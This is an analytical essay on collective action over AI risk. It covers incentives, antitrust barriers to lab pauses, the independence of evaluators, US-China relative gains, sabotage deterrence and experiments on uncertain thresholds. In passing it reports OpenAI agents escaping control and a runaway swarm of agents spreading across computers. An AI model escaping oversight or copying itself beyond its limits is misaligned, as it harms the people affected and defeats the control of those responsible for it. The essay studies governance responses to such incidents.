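In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus asked whether trade penalties could get countries to join an agreement to cut carbon emissions. In his model, 15 regions of the world choose whether to join a club whose members charge a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100, even a 10% tariff could not bring in all of them.

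A modest penalty can therefore be enough to enforce a modest demand. Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wanted countries to change trade law to forbid retaliation. Given Nikiforakis's experiment, that assumption looks like the weakest part of the proposal.

States that want to penalise an outsider usually need other states to join in, which is a joint response of its own. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin studied how they manage this by analysing about 100 cases of economic sanctions statistically and a few in detail. She found that other states cooperated more when the leading state accepted high costs itself and when it worked through an international institution.

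In 1982, the United States tried to stop Western European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Its own ban on grain sales to the Soviet Union had hurt American farmers, and it had recently lifted that ban. European governments refused to make a sacrifice that the United States had just stopped making, and it gave up within a year. In the same year, Britain got its European Community partners to ban Argentine imports within about two weeks of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands. Martin argues that the Community made this easier because Britain could link the ban to its other dealings with the same partners.

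The statistical evidence is weaker than the case studies, because states may turn to institutions mainly when they already expect support. Still, Martin's finding suggests that Anthropic's training delay could be useful even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because a lab or government that has already given something up is in a better position to demand penalties for those that have not.

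### What labs and states could offer or withhold

Several things that labs and states need could serve as selective incentives. Each has a different gap.

| Incentive | Who controls it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips and cloud computing | Exporting states, chipmakers, cloud providers | Actors that already have enough chips or can make their own |
| Government contracts | Governments | Labs that sell mainly to consumers or abroad |
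| Liability and insurance | Legislatures, courts, insurers | Harm that nobody can trace, or that exceeds what a lab can pay |
| Bonds forfeited for inaction | Whoever holds the money | Emergencies that the written triggers do not cover |
| Shared defensive tools | Labs and states that have them | Outsiders whose weakness endangers everyone |
| Legal protection for coordination | Legislatures and competition agencies | Labs that did not want to join anyway |

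Access to chips is the most powerful of these incentives, because no lab can train a frontier model without them. But export controls work as a selective incentive only if the target can get them lifted by cooperating. If a state expects to be denied chips whatever it does, the controls give it no reason to join a response and encourage it to build its own chip industry.

A government can more easily make its contracts conditional on participation. Mengesha suggests that labs with good emergency plans could become eligible for these contracts and receive public computing power and more lenient regulation. Labs with poor plans could face more intensive audits and have to hold more capital. The rewards would cost a government relatively little, but they might not matter much to a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

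A bond is useful because its size can be matched to the temptation not to act. In the five-actor example, a bond above 3 is enough if an actor that fails to act always loses it. If the authority proves the failure only half the time, the bond has to be above 6.

Liability gives labs a reason to prevent incidents, but it can make them less willing to respond openly, because reporting an incident gives evidence to people who may sue. In the autumn of 2026 a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would do more for joint responses if it also reduced the damages for labs that reported promptly and helped others. Insurance can also give each lab a financial interest in the others' safety, as it does for American operators of nuclear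 reactors, who must all pay in if one of them has an accident that its own insurance cannot cover.

Access to defensive tools, such as a method for detecting runaway agents, is more useful as a reward for joining before an incident than as something to withhold during one. ProMarket describes an alliance of large companies that shares sensitive information and best practices to protect the software that the internet runs on. Withholding such tools during an incident would be a mistake if the runaway system could then hide on a non-member's computers.

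American labs faced few of these incentives in 2026. The White House Accord sets no penalties, and Congress had not acted by the time the companies signed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

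Labs that coordinate may also be penalised for it. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids many agreements between rivals. If a lab expects legal trouble to lower its payoff from joining by another 2, the incentive in the five-actor example has to exceed 5 instead of 3.

The main antitrust rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering justifications. An agreement to stop developing models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

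The risk depends on how the pause comes about. Felstead assesses four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which labs pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

| How labs come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the labs have not agreed on anything |
| They sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a test | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
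| Each signs separately with the same auditor, which tells them all to pause if one model fails | In between, because one lab's failure still stops the others |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

The third view makes this problem worse. A pause is more likely to hold if labs commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these measures also prove that the labs have an agreement and show its terms.

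Safety may not be a defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

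On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argued that the company leaders' public exchange was an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

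The public exchange seems to be weak evidence of an agreement, since the leaders did not settle how much to slow down or when. Courts have also refused to treat similar behaviour by rivals as an agreement in itself. Still, the case shows that lab leaders can prompt a lawsuit just by endorsing a rival's proposal.

Sharing evidence about an incident carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause, but it still carries some. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports the Justice Department's position that exchanging information can break the law even without proof of price fixing. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless cooperated in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

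Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune. Altman replied that OpenAI could start without one. He was right about the first step, because a lab can admit outside evaluators without making an agreement with a rival. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. But Altman's answer does not cover a binding agreement among labs to pause together, which carries the greatest legal risk.

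The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, assembled a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them wanted something less than an exemption. Several recommended government guidance or "business review letters", in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers anonymously, so the panel is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

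Guidance may come from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust. They opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that the main harm from legal uncertainty is that some collaborations never happen. This is plausible, but the harm is very hard to measure, and a lab that never wanted to cooperate can use legal risk as an excuse.

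An antitrust exemption has less support. Some senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time. An American exemption would not resolve antitrust questions abroad, and the labs have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

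Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring labs to stop at specified danger levels, but considers such a law unlikely in the near term. A lab that obeys the law would not be conspiring with its rivals, and the law could also penalise labs that carry on. It would therefore address both antitrust concerns and free riding, at least among labs within its jurisdiction.

### How payments and penalties go wrong

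Someone has to impose the penalties, and each member would rather leave that to the others too. Suppose four of the five actors have joined and get 3 each. Bringing in the fifth would raise each of them to 5, so each could gain from imposing a penalty that lowered its own payoff by less than 2. But each would gain more if the other three imposed it. The costs are also uneven in practice. If states penalised a holdout by withholding chips, Nvidia and the Netherlands would lose sales, while a country that makes no chips would lose nothing. Within a country the problem is smaller, because taxpayers have to fund the regulator.

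Payments can reward the behaviour they are supposed to end. China and India got better terms from the ozone treaty by waiting to join, and the deal was probably still worth it for everyone. Later climate payments went badly wrong. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in rich countries could pay factories in poorer ones to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that a factory could earn almost twice as much this way as by selling the refrigerant, so it had a reason to produce more of both chemicals. A fund that compensated labs for shelving dangerous models would have the same flaw, because it would pay the most to labs that had built the most dangerous models.

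A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they suggested that parents came to see lateness as something they could buy. A lab that now holds back out of a sense of obligation might likewise treat a modest fine as the price of carrying on.

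Large labs may also shape the penalties to suit themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called on the government to require testing for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

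The suspicion is reasonable, because a test that costs every lab $50 million could ruin a start-up but is only a nuisance for Anthropic. But a rule can benefit the leading company and still make AI safer, so it is sensible to look at who writes the rule and who has to obey it. Legislators could exempt labs whose models are far from the frontier, and keep companies from deciding when a rival has broken the rules.

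### Whether monitors need the government behind them

The dispute over embedded evaluators tests the third view in practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them without being paid or threatened. Dave Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, thinks such voluntary arrangements cannot work. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are in the banks only because the government requires it. Karpf expects the industry to capture its monitors if there is no government oversight or threat of severe fines (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

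Karpf's reason is pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much while working beside Anthropic employees who do similar work, they will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

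The best reply is that voluntary access can come first and legal force later. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November 2026, when Congress had not yet passed a law requiring labs to admit them. They can learn now what access they need, which would help legislators write a workable rule. Investigators with voluntary access can also publish bad news, as METR did in its August report on OpenAI's agents. Amodei himself wants Congress to make the arrangement compulsory.

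Karpf's objection is strongest when a lab has the most to hide. A lab that dislikes what its evaluators are finding can dismiss them, and the only penalty is embarrassment. Nobody knows whether embarrassment would deter a lab from doing this if it was about to overtake its rivals.

His Enron comparison, however, supports a slightly different conclusion, that legally requiring an audit does not ensure the auditor is independent. American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Arthur Andersen was not independent because Enron chose it and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for services other than the audit.

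An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the same conclusion. The state required factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had a second team check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Frontier labs could copy much of this without waiting for Congress, by paying evaluators from a common pool and letting an outside body assign them, though any lab could still leave.

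## The view that staying out can be justified

On the fourth view, some labs and states are right to be reluctant, whereas the third view treats their reluctance as a problem to solve with money or penalties. A joint response may let a rival that cheats gain an advantage over a participant, depend on promises that nobody can check, address an exaggerated danger, or shield leading companies from competition. An actor that stays out for one of these reasons is not necessarily free riding, because it may not want the response to happen on the proposed terms. American and Chinese critics of Amodei's September 2026 essay raised most of these objections.

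### The suspicion that the labs wanted a cartel

David Sacks chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. When he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, he objected more to what they wanted in return than to slowing down. He told them to stop pretending they needed an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also opposed a government approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He doubted that METR was independent of Anthropic and saw no need for it to police companies that were not at the frontier.

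Sacks thought the labs already had selfish reasons to be careful. A lab whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He argued that after the attack on Hugging Face, giving up some power for reliability was good business. If he is right, each lab will take sensible precautions on its own, and a joint response adds little except a chance to restrict competition.

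Liability works better for incidents whose damage a lab can afford to pay for. From 9 December 2026, European Union law treats standalone software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for harm from defects, so victims need not prove negligence. But if a swarm of agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Amodei fears, the claims would bankrupt most labs, and a lab already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to prevent even greater damage.

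People with no obvious sympathy for Sacks shared his suspicion. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow concluded that the American giants are frightened of competition. He argued that they would love to stop battling each other and be protected from China, and that fear of AI might bring about both. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar charge in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Hanley and Rao oppose the antitrust exemption but not safety talks, and suggest how to structure the talks until the government provides better leadership.

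OpenAI revealed in mid-September that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). That supports Sacks's point that the labs did not need permission to start.

A joint slowdown can also preserve the current ranking of companies, which suits the leaders better than the challengers. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Meta was trying to catch up with the labs that had endorsed one. But the effect on competition depends on the terms. If only frontier labs slow down, the others get time to catch up. An expensive approval process for everyone would make it harder for them to catch up.

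Sacks and Trump also thought the alarm was exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Sacks also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning had set off the alarm (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon said he had acted on his own, but this dispute has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

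If the danger really is small, staying out is right for everyone. If the incident in the five-actor example were less serious, so that each contribution of 5 gave each actor 0.9 instead of 2, the whole group would gain 4.5 from each contribution, which is less than the 5 contributed.

### Why Chinese officials and researchers distrusted the proposal

Amodei called for a slowdown. In the same essay, he asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

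Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied more mildly, saying that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports both reactions.

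Chinese experts gave more specific reasons. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) put the suspicion of a commercial motive in its headline. Trump's adviser made much the same accusation against Anthropic.

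Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on safety while restricting China's access to computing power. A government that expects to stay behind whether or not it cooperates has little to gain from slowing down.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives a more personal account. Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming skills within a year. But he thinks delaying DeepSeek's training would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone openly and cheaply. Liu speaks only for himself, but many American lab employees made his first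 argument in July, that it makes no sense to slow down alone.

Sacks told the labs that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. The Chinese statements don't go that far. The officials were replying to an essay that described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, and they objected mainly to the restrictions it proposed on China. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025. Castillo and Chan add that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. None of this commits China to a sacrifice, but it suggests that China might join on other terms.

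### When a rival gains more

The United States and China can each object that the other would gain more from the same proposal. An equal slowdown would preserve the American lead, which is a poor deal for China, but the United States would lose that lead if it slowed alone.

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states often refuse agreements for this reason, even when they would benefit, because a rival might later use its larger gain against them. He expressed the value of an agreement to a state as

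U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is how much the state minds the difference. He expected k to be higher when the other state is a long-standing adversary than when it is an ally.

Suppose a joint response gives the leader a gain of 4 and its rival a gain of 6, because it lets the rival partly catch up. The leader subtracts k times the 2-point difference, where k is the weight it gives to that difference, so the response is worth 4 − 2k to it. The leader refuses when k exceeds 2, even though it gives up a gain of 4.

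| Value of the response to the leader | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, which gains 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Four rivals, which gain 4.5 on average | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

A small concession can save such a deal. If k is 3 and the rival gives the leader 0.3, the rival's gain falls to 5.7 and the leader's rises to 4.3. The difference shrinks to 1.4, so the leader values the deal at 0.1 and accepts. The rival could make this concession by paying more of the bill or accepting slightly tighter limits. Relative gains are therefore often a better reason to renegotiate than to stay out. But renegotiation fails if each side sincerely believes that the other gains more, because both will then demand a concession.

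Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why states would care about the difference. It models states that want only to be as well off as possible in the end. They still worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could benefit from using it to attack them. If war would leave the attacker worse off, they can ignore the difference and cooperate. For AI, then, k should depend on what a country could do with a lead of several months. It should be low if a lead mostly means better products, whereas Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a very high k.

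The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Those who fear unverifiable agreements therefore have a real precedent. But the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, probably lost little security, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A secret AI project could be more dangerous if it eventually allowed a country to disable its rival's weapons.

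Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worries about relative gains weaken quickly as the number of actors grows. Suppose the leader gains 4 from a deal, one of its four rivals gains 6, and the others gain 4 each. If the leader compares itself with its rivals' average gain of 4.5, the gap is 0.5, and it refuses only when k, the weight it puts on that gap relative to its own gain, exceeds 8. A state that rejects every unequal deal may also fall behind states that make deals with one another.

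Snidal's result is more encouraging for labs, which have several serious rivals, than for the United States and China, because relative gains matter most when there are only two actors. Adding more countries to the talks will not help much if the American government compares itself only with China.

### How far democracies can slow down without China

Amodei accepts much of the objection about China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". In a passage of his September essay that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down by up to the length of their lead, but if they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. A slowdown within that limit needs no Chinese cooperation.

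Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and start working at half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead then lasts 16 months, during which the American labs make eight months of progress. They have delayed dangerous capabilities by eight months, the same length as their original lead. Slowing more gently would make the lead last longer, but the total delay would be the same.

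The American lead may not allow a long enough delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On that estimate, using up the entire lead would give less than a year.

The lead is also hard to measure. Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures. If the true lead is four months and American labs slow down by eight, they end up four months behind. A cautious government would therefore slow its labs by much less than its best estimate of the lead.

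The lead might last longer if Chinese labs rely on American models. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT through a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry said the accusation was groundless and that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, delaying American releases would also slow Chinese labs somewhat.

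Restricting chip sales could also lengthen the lead. Anthropic has written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and it attributes much of their current position to their advantage in computing power. But Chinese critics of Amodei's plan disliked these restrictions most. The restrictions make it easier for the United States to slow down without China, but they also make China less likely to slow down.

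### Defending oneself or threatening a rival's project

An actor that stays out can protect itself by strengthening its own defences. This requires no trust in rivals and no inspections, and it worked for Hugging Face in July. It can also make a joint response harder to arrange.

In the all-or-nothing version of the five-actor example, joining costs 5 and saves each actor 10 if all five join. Suppose the 10 is harm from an uncontained incident, and an actor can halve it by spending 2 on its own defences. Staying out then costs the actor 7 instead of 10. Joining costs it 5 if everyone joins but 15 if the response fails, so it should join only if the chance that all four others join is above 80%. Without the defences, the threshold is 50%. If the four others decide independently and are equally likely to join, each has to be about 95% likely to join, compared with 84% without the defences.

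Not all defence weakens the common effort in this way. A state that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software protects everyone who runs it, even if that state never joins a joint response. But no country's own defences can shut down a system running on computers abroad, and many companies and governments can't afford good defences.

A more aggressive alternative is to threaten rivals' AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, and since every state would expect this, none would make such a bid. The sabotage could begin with covert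 cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical strikes on data centres.

The three think that great powers are already more or less in this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Their proposal should appeal to anyone who thinks China would cheat on a treaty, since a state can make threats without its rival's consent. But it still needs some cooperation. They want states to make clear which kinds of project would provoke which responses, and to build data centres away from cities.

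Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably tracking a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A state could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack without cause. The events of 2026 support his argument, since even OpenAI was slow to find the swarm in its own systems, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know far less than the lab. This uncertainty could make states more careful, but it could also lead them to attack early.

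Peter Wildeford raised further objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). AI progresses gradually, and nobody has agreed which step should trigger a response, whereas a nuclear attack is an obvious line to cross. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since the target can repair its data centres and protect them better. The target might retaliate, and the conflict could escalate.

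Threats are also less effective against AI accidents. They can discourage a government from deliberately seeking dominance, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to escape. Fear of an attack might even lead a state to hide that one of its labs had lost control of an AI, when other countries most needed to know.

### Joining only in part

Many of the reasons for refusing a slowdown apply less strongly to narrower measures. If two states agree to report AI incidents to each other, neither has to stop training, and neither gains much on the other. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent. It set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft, and both countries went on building up their navies.

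This approach has some support among labs. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted a national framework with clear incident-reporting rules, and said the company would also advocate compatible international approaches to managing risk. Meta signed the White House Accord less than two weeks after news broke that Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. This fits Barrett's finding that agreements attract more members when they require less.

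Even reporting can give away secrets, but states could limit this by first reporting that something has escaped and what it is attacking, and withholding details of the model unless others need them. But reporting will not slow a race, so a reporting agreement would offer very little to someone who thinks the race is the main danger, as many supporters of pacing do.

The case for staying out is weakest when a dangerous system is already spreading. A swarm that took over much of the internet would also harm the countries that had refused to help. The United States might lose more than China, because it has more data centres and more of the leading labs. If containment prevented losses of 6 for the leader and 4 for its rival, a leader concerned about relative gains would have a reason to join. The earlier figures, 4 for the leader and 6 for its rival, fit a long slowdown better than an emergency.

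Actors may be tempted to free ride even when an incident threatens all of them. The shared threat gives an actor the most reason to help when nobody else can do its part. If a runaway system is copying itself onto one country's cloud servers, that country can't leave the job to others and expect to be safe. Its government could therefore be justified in refusing a joint slowdown but have no good excuse for leaving those servers on.

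### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Sacks and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Much of their dispute is about facts: how dangerous the next models will be, whether lawsuits and customers make labs careful enough, what China would agree to, how far ahead the United States is, and whether inspectors could find a hidden training run. Better information would narrow these disputes, but they may last a long time because governments and labs keep much of the evidence secret.

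Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose racing makes an AI catastrophe 2 percentage points more likely and a Chinese lead 20 points less likely. Someone should then want to slow down rather than race if they think a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Altman seemed to make this kind of judgement when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

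Who should control the most capable AI is largely a question of values too. Anthropic wants democracies to lead, while Liu wants the best models to be open and cheap for everyone. Facts still matter, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. But Liu might accept that risk to keep a few companies from holding so much power.

Grieco's k combines the two kinds of disagreement. What a rival could do with its lead is a factual question, and a government would have less reason to refuse to join if it learned the lead was harmless. But it might still refuse because it wants to be first.

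## Whether doubt about the danger keeps actors out

David Sacks opposed a coordinated slowdown partly because he thought the alarm about AI was exaggerated. Better evidence of danger should bring labs and states into a joint response if doubts like his keep them out, but it will change little if they stay out because joining is expensive or would help a rival.

The four views differ on how evidence of the danger would affect who joins. On the fourth view, doubt is a good reason to stay out, so an actor with no other reason should join once the doubt has gone. On the third, evidence should have little effect without payments or penalties, because an actor that believes in the danger can still leave the work to others. On the first, an actor needs to see the evidence and to know that the others have seen it and will act on it. On the second, evidence should mainly persuade the actors that turn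 out to have the most at stake.

Researchers have tested the effect of doubt with games in which a group must reach a target together or risk a loss. The target represents a danger threshold, the amount of joint effort needed to prevent a disaster. It differs from the participation thresholds of individual actors.

### When players know the odds

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced this kind of game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

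A student who paid a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left. The table compares that with what a student could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

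When the chance of loss was 10%, the students were right not to reach the target, since even a successful group could expect to end up poorer than one that paid nothing. People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may therefore disagree about joining without either side being selfish. But when the chance was 90%, half of the ten groups still failed, although success was worth five times as much to each student as doing nothing. Most of those failures were narrow, and the ten groups collected about €118 on average. The students could see one another's payments but could not discuss a plan.

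Later work supports the finding about the odds of loss. In Spain in 2018, people played a similar game once a day for 28 days and contributed more at a 90% chance of loss than at 60%. They raised their contributions as soon as the risk rose, but lowered them only slowly after it fell. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment with new players in June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. Contributions and success rates were much the same, so living through a real disaster had not made people more cooperative in general. An AI incident may similarly do little to make labs cooperate unless it changes their beliefs about AI.

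### Why an unknown danger threshold is worse than an unknown loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) separated doubt about how bad a disaster would be from doubt about how much effort would prevent it. They had groups of ten students buy chips for a common pool. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

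In the basic version, students knew the group needed 150 chips. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the group might need anything from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel chose the number after everyone had bought their chips. The fourth version combined both kinds of doubt.

| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
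|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the danger threshold made it collapse. The difference was in how much one student's chips could achieve. Suppose the group knows it needs 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 15 each. The tenth can save €5.25 by buying none, after allowing for the €0.05 payments, but then loses €15. Buying 15 chips is the better choice even if the loss turns out to be only €10. This makes it an assurance game, in which each student does best by contributing if the others do.

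If the group might need anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, any single chip is unlikely to be decisive. Within that range, each extra chip makes the loss one percentage point less likely, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 from an expensive chip that cost €1. The ten students together gain €2 from that chip, so they would be best off buying all 200, but each would rather leave the expensive chips to the others. Doubt about the danger threshold has therefore turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

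The students' pledges were also less reliable when they didn't know how many chips the group needed. In that case, 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% met or exceeded their pledges when they knew the number. Many proposed targets to encourage the others to buy, rather than because they planned to meet them. If labs are in the same position, their statements about pacing won't reliably predict what they do until they agree on where the danger begins.

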